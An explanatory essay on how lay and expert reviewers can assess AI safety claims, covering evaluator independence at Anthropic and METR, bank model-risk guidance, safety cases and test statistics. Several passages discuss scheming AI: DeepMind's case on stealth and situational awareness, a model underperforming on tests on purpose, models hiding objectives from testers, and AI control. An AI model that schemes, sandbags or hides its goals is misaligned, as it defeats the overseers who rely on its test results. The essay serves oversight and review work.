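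Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, attack its newest models to find weaknesses and test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need independence, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the partners who run the project might worry more about losing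 it.

Government funding would free evaluators from dependence on the developer, but the government can also put pressure on them. The Associated Press has reported that US government staff who test AI models were reporting informally to the White House. This does not show that anyone changed a result, but political staff who hear about findings outside the normal channels can ask for a faster test or gentler wording without leaving a record. Evaluators need protection from both the developer and the government, and a written rule about who sees draft findings, and when, would be an easy first step.

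### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review shows what an outside reviewer can achieve with deep access and no fee, and what the developer can still control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

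METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and may also be a good one for safety, but a company would give the same reason if the material were merely embarrassing.

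The terms did allow METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing. It could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. For a board member or an official, this is much better than an edited report that looks complete, but they still have to take METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusions.

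These terms were better than some earlier ones. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the company's safety reporting. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. But a veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know it exists.

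METR has also shown that a reviewer who depends on the developer's goodwill can still be blunt. In a review from the spring, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from one of its models automating research was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. It criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A reviewer without machine learning training could catch that last mistake by checking the original answers.

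### "Effective challenge" inside an organisation

Internal reviewers cannot be independent in the same sense, because the organisation that wants the system also employs them. Banks have lived with this problem for a long time. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which introduced a useful test called "effective challenge". It meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get something done about them. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on three things:

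- *Incentives.* Reviewers should be separate enough from the people who build the model, and their pay and the culture around them should reward finding problems.
- *Competence.* They need the technical knowledge to analyse the model and criticise it.
- *Influence.* They need explicit authority, standing among their colleagues and the support of senior managers, so that their objections lead to changes.

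A hospital can apply the test to the scan tool in an afternoon. If the lead reviewer's annual targets include introducing two AI tools by December, the incentives are wrong. If nobody on the team can check whether the training and test data share patients, the competence is missing. If the chief executive announced the purchase to the local newspaper before the review began, the team probably has no influence, however good its report is. Failing on any one of these makes the challenge ineffective, so averaging them would be a mistake.

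On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew the model risk booklet in the handbook for national bank examiners and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

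The new guidance keeps effective challenge in a slightly different form, which calls for appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to bring about change. It still treats misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a potential conflict of interest, but the agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank's risk management is organised. This view has some merit, since a separate department that approves everything is no use. But an outsider has to read the work to judge its rigour, whereas verifying a separate reporting line takes a few minutes.

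The new guidance is also weaker and narrower. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) because they are new and changing quickly. A bank reviewing a chatbot can still use the test of incentives, competence and influence, but it should not claim that the guidance requires this.

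The guidance on bought-in systems applies more closely to a hospital's situation. The agencies accept that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they still expect someone inside or outside the bank to validate the product, and they expect the bank to keep monitoring the product's results.

### The case for staying close to the developer

Some people think that keeping reviewers at a distance makes reviews worse, because the developer holds most of the knowledge and a reviewer who stays off-site will miss much of it. Anthropic makes this argument for giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools.

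The autumn assessment is decent evidence for this view. In August, Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic was less certain and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less reason to think so, so in this case closeness to the developer led to a finding that was less comfortable for it.

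Still, the developer decides how long the close relationship lasts. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, while Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. This seems to be the essay's strongest point, and it doesn't depend on anyone's friendships. METR has acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies. That need shaped the process in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and participants could leave quietly.

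The aviation regulator relied on Boeing staff to review parts of the 737 MAX, which is often cited as a warning against leaving both knowledge and judgement with the company. It is better for reviewers to learn about the system from the developer but judge it independently. Some members of the review team could spend weeks with the engineers, while another member who has never met them reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the developer's claim. The non-specialist could well take that second role.

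### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can no longer shop for a lenient reviewer | Somebody must run the scheme, and the reviewer may not know this type of system |
| Pooled fees | A harsh report no longer threatens the reviewer's income | A levy or public money, and a fixed fee can tempt reviewers to do as little as possible |
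| Rotation | Friendships and habits have less time to form | Each new reviewer starts out ignorant and leans more on the developer's explanations |
| Back-checks | False or careless results become risky to report | A second team with the same access, and only repeatable results qualify |
| Guaranteed access | The developer no longer selects all the evidence | Security risks, staff time and more contact with the developer's staff |
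| Publication rights | The developer cannot quietly soften or bury a finding | Trade secrets or dangerous details may leak, so the developer may share less |

Of the remedies, rotating reviewers needs the most care when they lack a technical background. Rotation addresses social ties between reviewers and the developer, but it makes reviewers more dependent on the developer's explanations, because a new reviewer usually has to learn the system from someone who works for the developer. Replacing one or two members at a time would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole team. It also helps if outgoing reviewers write down which of the developer's explanations turned out to be wrong.

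The others work better in combination. Pooled fees without back-checks would remove reviewers' reason to please the developer but give them no particular reason to work hard, which may be why the Gujarat package included both. Reviewers also need both access and publication rights, because without publication rights they may have to keep quiet about the problems they find, and without access they can publish only an opinion of the file the developer gives them. For general-purpose models, where few evaluators know the field and everyone in it knows each other, guaranteed access and the right to disclose redactions are probably more urgent than random assignment. The developer must not be able to withdraw either right during the review, so both should be guaranteed by law, or at least by a contract with a penalty.

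Conflict-of-interest declarations take less effort than anything in the table, and a reviewer should make one in any case. The declaration should cover the past few years and any talks about future work, and include ties to the developer's competitors as well as to the developer. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an AI company that agreed to assess OpenAI in November 2026, after Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. A declaration lets the person in charge move a reviewer with a conflict to a different task, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

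A hospital buying the scan tool can make its review more independent before it signs a contract, even though it cannot create a national fee pool. The review team can write its questions before the company's first presentation, so that the presentation does not influence them. It can require written answers and show them to a specialist who has no dealings with the company. Testing the tool on the hospital's own past scans also helps, because the company does not choose the scans. For this test to be independent, the hospital's radiologists need to decide which scans contain a bleed. The contract should let the hospital publish the results, even if they are bad, and share them with any hospital that asks.

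## Fixing the claim and testing the argument for it

Suppose the scan tool's file opens with the sentence "The tool is safe and accurate." Nobody can review that sentence, because almost any result would fit it. If the tool missed a third of all bleeds, the company could reply that it had meant only large bleeds, or only scans from newer scanners. So the hospital's team first has to get the company to commit to a claim that could turn out to be false.

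### Rewriting "the scan tool is safe and accurate"

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a similar sentence about an insulin pump: "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use." He ties each vague term to a document. The design document specifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and official guidance defines "adequately safe" to mean that the maker has reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. Writing the claim down gives people something definite to test without assuming that it is true.

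The hospital can do the same for the scan tool by asking six questions.

1. *Which system?* Version 2.3, with the flagging threshold that the company set at the factory. A lower threshold would catch more bleeds and raise more false alarms, so in practice it would be a different tool.
2. *For what use?* Reordering the emergency reading list while a radiologist still reads every scan. This rules out leaving unflagged scans until the morning.
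3. *On which patients and machines?* Adults with no brain surgery in the past six months, scanned on the hospital's two scanner models. The team should insist that blurred scans count, because the software will receive them.
4. *What harm?* A patient with a bleed waits too long for a radiologist to read the scan.
5. *What threshold?* The tool flags at least 85% of bleeds and at most 10% of scans without one, and no more than 1 in 100 patients with a bleed waits over an hour. The hospital's radiologists should choose these limits before they see the test results, or they may pick limits that the tool happens to meet.
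6. *For how long?* Twelve months, or until somebody changes the tool, the scanners or the scanners' software.

The claim now reads:

> For twelve months after installation, version 2.3 of the tool, at its factory threshold, will flag at least 85% of brain bleeds and at most 10% of bleed-free scans. This covers all adult emergency patients whom the hospital scans on its two scanner models, except those who have had brain surgery in the past six months. A radiologist will still read every scan, and no more than 1 in 100 patients with a bleed will wait over an hour. The claim lapses if anyone changes the tool, the scanners or the scanners' software.

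The numbers are invented, and the new version is much clumsier than the old one, but the hospital can check every part of it. The company might accept the 85% but refuse to sign the one-hour limit, because it does not control how many radiologists work at night. That would be a fair objection, and the hospital would then have to support that part of the claim itself.

A team that does not know where to start can borrow questions from EASA. In September 2026, EASA offered aviation authorities a set of "lines of enquiry" for early talks with applicants. The questions cover six areas and need very little adaptation.

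| EASA's area | One of its questions, shortened | A usable answer for the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function and context | What should nobody use the system for? | Ruling out a bleed, or sorting children's scans |
| Safety impact | Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? | Separate results for blurred scans and very small bleeds |
| AI assurance | How did the developer select and label the data? | The hospitals' names, the number of radiologists per scan and the rule for disagreements |
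| Human role | Is the expected human role realistic? | Reading times from a night shift with one radiologist |
| Operational monitoring | How will anyone notice drift, misuse or incidents? | A monthly count of missed bleeds and the name of the person who receives it |
| Authority capability and access | What can the reviewer examine directly, and what needs independent assessment? | The hospital runs the tool on its own past scans, and a specialist checks the patient lists |

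EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants to describe the function, limits, human role, data, evidence and monitoring before anyone discusses the route to approval. A hospital could similarly ask for written answers before it agrees to a demonstration. EASA's questions don't cover a version number, a numerical limit or an expiry date, so the reviewer has to ask for those as well.

### How a safety case works

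A precise claim still needs support, which a developer can provide in a safety case. This is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins traces the idea to British industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, nuclear, car and defence companies now write safety cases, and some AI developers have started to.

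A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. The main claim breaks down into smaller claims, evidence such as a test report supports the smallest ones, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. People most often leave out the argument. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work from the 1950s underlies most safety-case methods, called this link between evidence and claim the warrant. If the evidence is a test report showing that the tool flagged 92 of 100 bleeds, the warrant is the reason to expect a similar result at another hospital, which the company may never have written down.

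Engineers often draw all this as a diagram of boxes and arrows, but a table works just as well for a small case. The table below sets out what the scan company's argument needs. Reviewers fill in the last two columns with a defeater (a specific reason to doubt a step or its evidence) and what would answer it.

| What has to be true | Evidence in the file | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
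| The tool flagged at least 85% of bleeds in the test | It flagged 92 of 100 | The company left out ten unreadable scans that showed bleeds | The result with those ten included |
| The model had not seen those patients in training | A note that the company split the data by scan | Two scans of one patient could be on both sides of the split | The patient list for each data set |
| The test labels are correct | Two radiologists labelled each scan | They may have seen the tool's output first | Written labelling instructions |
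| The hospital's scans resemble the test scans | A table of patient ages and scanner makes | The hospital's scanners received new image-processing software last spring | A test on the hospital's own recent scans |
| Few patients with a bleed wait over an hour | None | One radiologist covers the whole night | Reading times from night shifts |
| All this stays true for a year | A promise to "monitor performance" | Nobody has agreed to count missed bleeds | A named person, a monthly count and a limit that triggers a halt |

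The reviewers first assume that all the evidence is perfect and ask whether the conclusion would then follow. Here it would not, because the company's evidence covers only accuracy, while its conclusion that patients are safe also depends on how long they wait. Reviewers can notice this gap without knowing anything about machine learning.

Reviewers then go through the steps one at a time and list defeaters. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting a claim, by offering evidence that it is false, from undercutting it, by showing that the support for it fails even if the claim is true. Three missed bleeds in a trial at a neighbouring hospital would help to rebut the accuracy claim. The new scanner software only undercuts it, since the tool may still work well with the new images. Reviewers also need to look for dangers that the developer never listed. In Hawkins's example, the pump maker's log listed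 low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection but not allergic reactions, although experience with earlier pumps had shown that some patients are allergic to the materials.

He gives developers five ways to respond to a defeater. They can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons for more confidence in the evidence, put a working procedure in place, or monitor for the problem while the system is in use. He also advises focusing on challenges that could change the conclusion. In a long list of minor objections, readers could miss the important one about the ten missing scans.

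The weakest step in this argument is probably the inference that the tool will work at this hospital as it did at the test hospitals. The company's only evidence for it is the table of ages and scanner makes, which would look the same even if the tool failed on every image from the new software. The waiting-time step has no evidence, but the hospital can get some from its own records, and the likely harm is easy to estimate. If ten more scans arrive while a missed bleed is waiting, and the tool wrongly flags one of them, a radiologist who takes six minutes per scan will reach the bleed six minutes later. That delay matters, but much less than the harm from a tool that misses half the bleeds.

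Finally, the reviewers build a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion. They might argue that the file does not show the tool will flag 85% of bleeds at this hospital, because the company chose the test hospitals, removed the hardest scans and never tested the current image software. They do not have to prove the tool will fail. Writing out the counter-case helps them see whether their separate doubts add up to a reason to refuse.

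### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues (2026) carried out this kind of review on a much harder claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In 2025, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm even if it had such goals, and did not try to prove that it had none.

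The argument has two branches. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It then claimed, from test results, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. In symbols:

$$\text{harm} \Rightarrow (\text{stealth} \wedge \text{awareness}), \qquad \neg\,\text{stealth} \vee \neg\,\text{awareness}, \qquad \therefore\ \neg\,\text{harm}$$

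The logic is valid, so a reviewer has to challenge the premises. Barrett and colleagues also objected to the "or" and wanted DeepMind to argue that the model lacked both abilities, so that the conclusion would not depend on a single set of tests.

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The team first studied safety-case methods. Each member then read the case alone and wrote down doubts before hearing anyone else's, to avoid groupthink. Next, the team examined the scope of the claim, drew their own model of the system, independently worked out how severe harm might occur, and compared the result with DeepMind's account. Pairs of reviewers checked the logic and weighed the evidence, and the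 team finished by writing three counter-cases.

Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The headline claim was that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but the abstract said it was "almost certainly incapable" of doing so, and the argument covered only harm through scheming. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research.

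DeepMind had also supplied no model of the system or its setting. The case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant one laboratory or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers drew their own model of the system, with eleven components, including memory, software tools, monitors and the people who approve actions. DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model at the centre.

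DeepMind described its support for one premise, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

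They listed twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. Their complaint was mainly that DeepMind had named serious doubts and still concluded that the case held, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

Two members of the team also tried to weigh the evidence formally. For each claim $C$ and body of evidence $E$, they asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

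$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

A ratio well above 1 means that the evidence supports the claim, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. The ratio for the company's table of ages and scanner brands is close to 1. Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers, because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven awareness tests, for instance, measured much the same thing. The researchers used a verbal scale instead. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked these abilities in real use.

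The pair thought the exercise was worth doing because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* gives some support to their caution about numbers, reporting little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a safety case gives trustworthy results in practice. A lay team can skip these calculations and still ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false.

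The review has its own weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which would be harsh if DeepMind meant it as research, and they acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop the method they used, and they did not compare it with any other. They had already made many of their findings in the first, unstructured reading, so it is hard to say how much the later work added. The review was also slow. It appeared almost a year after the case, which DeepMind had expected to hold for successor models over about four months. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before reviewing it further, which is what a hospital should do.

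### Which of these findings a lay reader could have made

All six reviewers had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, and between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models. Some were new to safety cases, so the method can be learned fairly quickly. But the number of problems each reviewer spotted on first reading was clearly correlated with their experience of AI, AI testing and safety work.

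Still, a good share of what they found required only patience. The sorting below is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested what lay readers would find in the same case.

| Finding | What it takes to make it | Careful lay reader? |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | Looking for one | Yes |
| The headline claim is broader than the argument | Comparing two sentences | Yes |
| "Internal deployment" could mean one laboratory or all of Google | Asking who will use the model | Yes |
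| DeepMind left acknowledged doubts unresolved | Making a list and ticking off the answers | Yes |
| A short paragraph stands in for "threat modelling and examples" | Following the reference | Yes |
| Ordinary mistakes have caused severe harm without any stealth | Knowledge of past accidents | Perhaps |
| The cited research does not support the required level of awareness | Reading machine learning papers | No |
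| Nine of the eleven awareness tests overlap | Understanding what each test measures | No |
| Memory and tools could give the model abilities that the tests missed | Knowledge of how companies deploy models | No |
| The model may have underperformed on purpose | Knowledge of how models behave under test | No |

Most of the problems a lay reader can find are in the claim, while most of those that take a specialist to find are in the evidence. A board member could have sent this case back with good reasons. If DeepMind had then fixed the wording, defined the harm and described the setting, the same board member might have approved it, although the evidence would have been just as weak. Lay reviewers who find nothing wrong with the wording still need a specialist to check the evidence before they approve a case.

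### The dispute over safety cases

Some safety engineers think the whole approach encourages people to deceive themselves. Their best example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire in the air over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and reported the findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

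The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", as Haddon-Cave put it, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise that missed the key dangers. The independent check failed too. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports his finding that one adviser signed off BAE's reports, or approved their sign-off, without reading them.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the trouble starts earlier. By Hawkins's account, her main objection is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and ignore the rest. They also tend to write the case after finishing the design, when people are reluctant to hear about problems. Regulators may pick up the bias by adopting the outlook of whoever presents the evidence. In a discussion of this bias on a safety engineers' mailing list, in the thread *NYTimes: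 The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation did not suffer badly from it. The 737 MAX crashes a few years later made aviation a less reassuring comparison.

Other defenders have challenged Leveson's evidence. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objected that published data, for example from the North Sea, did not support one of her boldest statements, though he thought her paper a useful reminder of the limits of safety cases. The defenders concede more about confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it a credible risk, and Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of it.

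The usual reply is that hostile review corrects for the bias. Following Leveson's own advice, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy. Hawkins wants developers to start sooner, looking for defeaters each time they add a layer to the argument, while they can still change the design. He would also keep a record of the defeaters they answered, so that later readers can see what they considered.

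This reply seems right but incomplete. The DeepMind review found ten defeaters that the developer had not listed, so a determined outsider can add something. But having an outside adviser did not help the Nimrod, because the adviser did not do the job. Nobody has shown that hostile review reduces accidents. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft, and he did not want to abolish safety cases. He proposed replacing them with "Risk Cases", which according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Lay reviewers can reasonably demand the same, and send back a file that is too long for anyone to read properly.

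### Claims that something is absent

Even a well-written claim and an honest argument may need evidence that tests cannot provide. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this about general-purpose models in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Behavioural tests record what a model does in response to set inputs. They work well for showing that a model has an ability or stays within a set limit on bias or errors, but badly for showing that it has no hidden objectives or does not deceive its testers. This is because a model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

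The ratio from the weighing exercise shows how serious this is. Suppose a model without the hidden objective always passes. Let $h$ be the chance that a model with the objective hides it throughout the tests, and let $m$ be the chance that the tests miss it when the model is not hiding it. Then a clean record supports the claim of absence by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)\,m}$$

If models never hide anything and the tests miss one case in ten, the factor is 10, which is decent evidence. If a model with the objective would hide it half the time, the factor drops to about 1.8. Perfect tests would raise it only to 2, no matter how many the developer ran. For the scan tool, $h$ is practically zero, because nothing in its training would lead it to treat test scans differently from patients' scans. For the most capable general-purpose models, nobody knows what $h$ is.

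Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and concluded that none consistently matched the claims it covers with evidence outsiders can check. They checked only four against the primary legal text, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

One objection they discuss is that better tests, combined with safety cases, would be enough, as they are for aircraft and medical devices. They agree for narrow claims, but reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which these products operate. The most capable general-purpose models do not yet have comparable limits. Another objection is that the real problem is outsiders' lack of access to models. They also want outsiders to have more access, but most voluntary access today only allows more behavioural tests.

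Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a simple detector on a model's internal activity, and it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept critics' objection that such methods are immature, so they suggest a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement. The objection they consider strongest is that internal evidence could be just as fragile and only look more scientific. They would combine three kinds of internal evidence to reduce that risk. If the pilot failed, they would have governments ask developers for narrower claims.

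The most useful objection for a lay reviewer comes from people who work on AI control, the practice of arranging a model's use so that it can do little harm even if it has bad objectives. Seth and Sankarapu answer that limiting harm this way does not show what the model is like, and that laws often concern the model itself. That is true, but a hospital mostly needs to know what could happen to its patients. Suppose the maker of the chatbot that drafts discharge letters claims the chatbot has no hidden preference for one company's drugs. The hospital cannot confirm this by reading sample letters, but it can have a pharmacist check every prescription before a letter goes out, and test whether the pharmacist catches wrong drugs planted in the drafts.

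## Checking the test results

Under the hospital's claim, the tool must flag at least 85% of scans with a bleed and at most 10% of scans without one, and the company's test should support both limits. The company tested the tool on 1,000 scans, 100 of which showed a bleed. The tool flagged 92 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 90 of the other 900. Anyone with a calculator can work out that these results support only one of the two limits.

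### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the tool flags, here 92 out of 100, or 92%. Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other, so a developer that reports only one has given an incomplete result.

A second test on 100 different bleeds might find 89 or 95. To see how far the true sensitivity $p$ could be from 92%, ask which values of $p$ would make the observed share $\hat p$ unsurprising. In about 95% of tests on $n$ bleeds, the observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the plausible values of $p$ are those for which

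$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If $p$ is 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.07, the distance from 0.85 to 0.92. If $p$ is 0.959, both sides are 0.039. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 85% to 96%. Statisticians call this a Wilson interval, and free online calculators can compute it from the two counts.

A cautious reviewer compares the worse end of the interval with the limit. The sensitivity only just passes, since one more missed bleed would have pushed the lower end below 84%. The false alarm rate does not pass, because the tool wrongly flagged exactly 10% of the bleed-free scans and the interval runs from about 8% to 12%, so the true rate could easily be over the limit. The company would have needed 72 false alarms or fewer to rule that out.

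The interval accounts only for chance in which scans ended up in the test, not for the ten unreadable scans that the company left out. If those scans had been counted and the tool had caught four of their ten bleeds, the interval would run from about 80% to 92%, and the sensitivity would fail too.

Developers often report accuracy, the share of all scans that the tool sorted correctly. Here it is 90.2%, only 0.2 percentage points more than software would score if it never flagged anything. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives accuracy as an example of the wrong measure when one outcome is much more common than the other.

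### Why most flags at the hospital will be wrong

The company filled a tenth of its test set with bleeds. This is reasonable, because at this hospital's rate of 2% of head scans, it would have needed 5,000 scans to collect 100 bleeds. But the share of scans with a bleed, called the prevalence, affects how likely a flagged scan is to show one. Suppose the hospital runs the tool on 10,000 scans and it performs exactly as well as in the test.

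| | Company's test | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 200 |
| Bleeds flagged | 92 | 184 |
| Bleeds missed | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 51% | 16% |
| Share of unflagged scans with a bleed | 1.0% | 0.2% |

With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and prevalence $\pi$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

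At the hospital, a radiologist would open about six flagged scans for every bleed found. That may be acceptable for a tool that only reorders a list, but radiologists who expected half the flags to be right could soon stop hurrying to open flagged scans.

The last row of the table can mislead in the other direction. A salesperson could truthfully say that 99.8% of unflagged scans at the hospital would have no bleed, but 98% of all scans there have no bleed anyway.

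### Results for small groups

The hospital's claim excludes patients who had brain surgery in the past six months but covers those who had it earlier. Suppose 12 of the 100 bleeds in the test were in patients with earlier surgery, and the tool found 8 of those 12. That is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 86%. The tool might miss most bleeds in these patients, or it might do as well for them as the claim requires.

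The result doesn't establish that the tool catches only two-thirds of bleeds after surgery, but it shouldn't be dismissed just because the interval includes 85%. Four of the tool's eight misses were among these 12 patients. If earlier surgery made no difference, this many would occur in the group by chance in only about one in 150 tests. The result is less alarming if somebody looked through many groups to find this one. With 20 unrelated groups, the chance that at least one would look this bad is about 13%.

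Reviewers should ask for more scans from such patients. About 85 bleeds would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side. Until the company has them, the hospital could exclude these patients from the claim, or the company could report the small numbers and say that it does not know. Reviewers should also ask for the counts behind every subgroup percentage, because a figure of 67% could come from 12 patients or 1,200.

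### What a test with no failures proves

Developers of general-purpose models often report that something never happened. Suppose a company tries 300 times to get harmful instructions out of a chatbot and fails every time. If the chance of a harmful answer is $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance equal to 5%:

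$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system has no failures in $n$ independent attempts, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of $3/n$ on its failure rate. The rule works well once $n$ is above about 30. For 300 attempts without a failure, the upper bound is 1%.

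If the chatbot receives 100,000 similar requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 harmful answers daily. The true rate may be much lower. But even a model that gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, or 100 times a day, would have a 74% chance of completing the 300 attempts without a failure. To bring the bound down to one harmful answer a day, the company would need 300,000 attempts without a failure.

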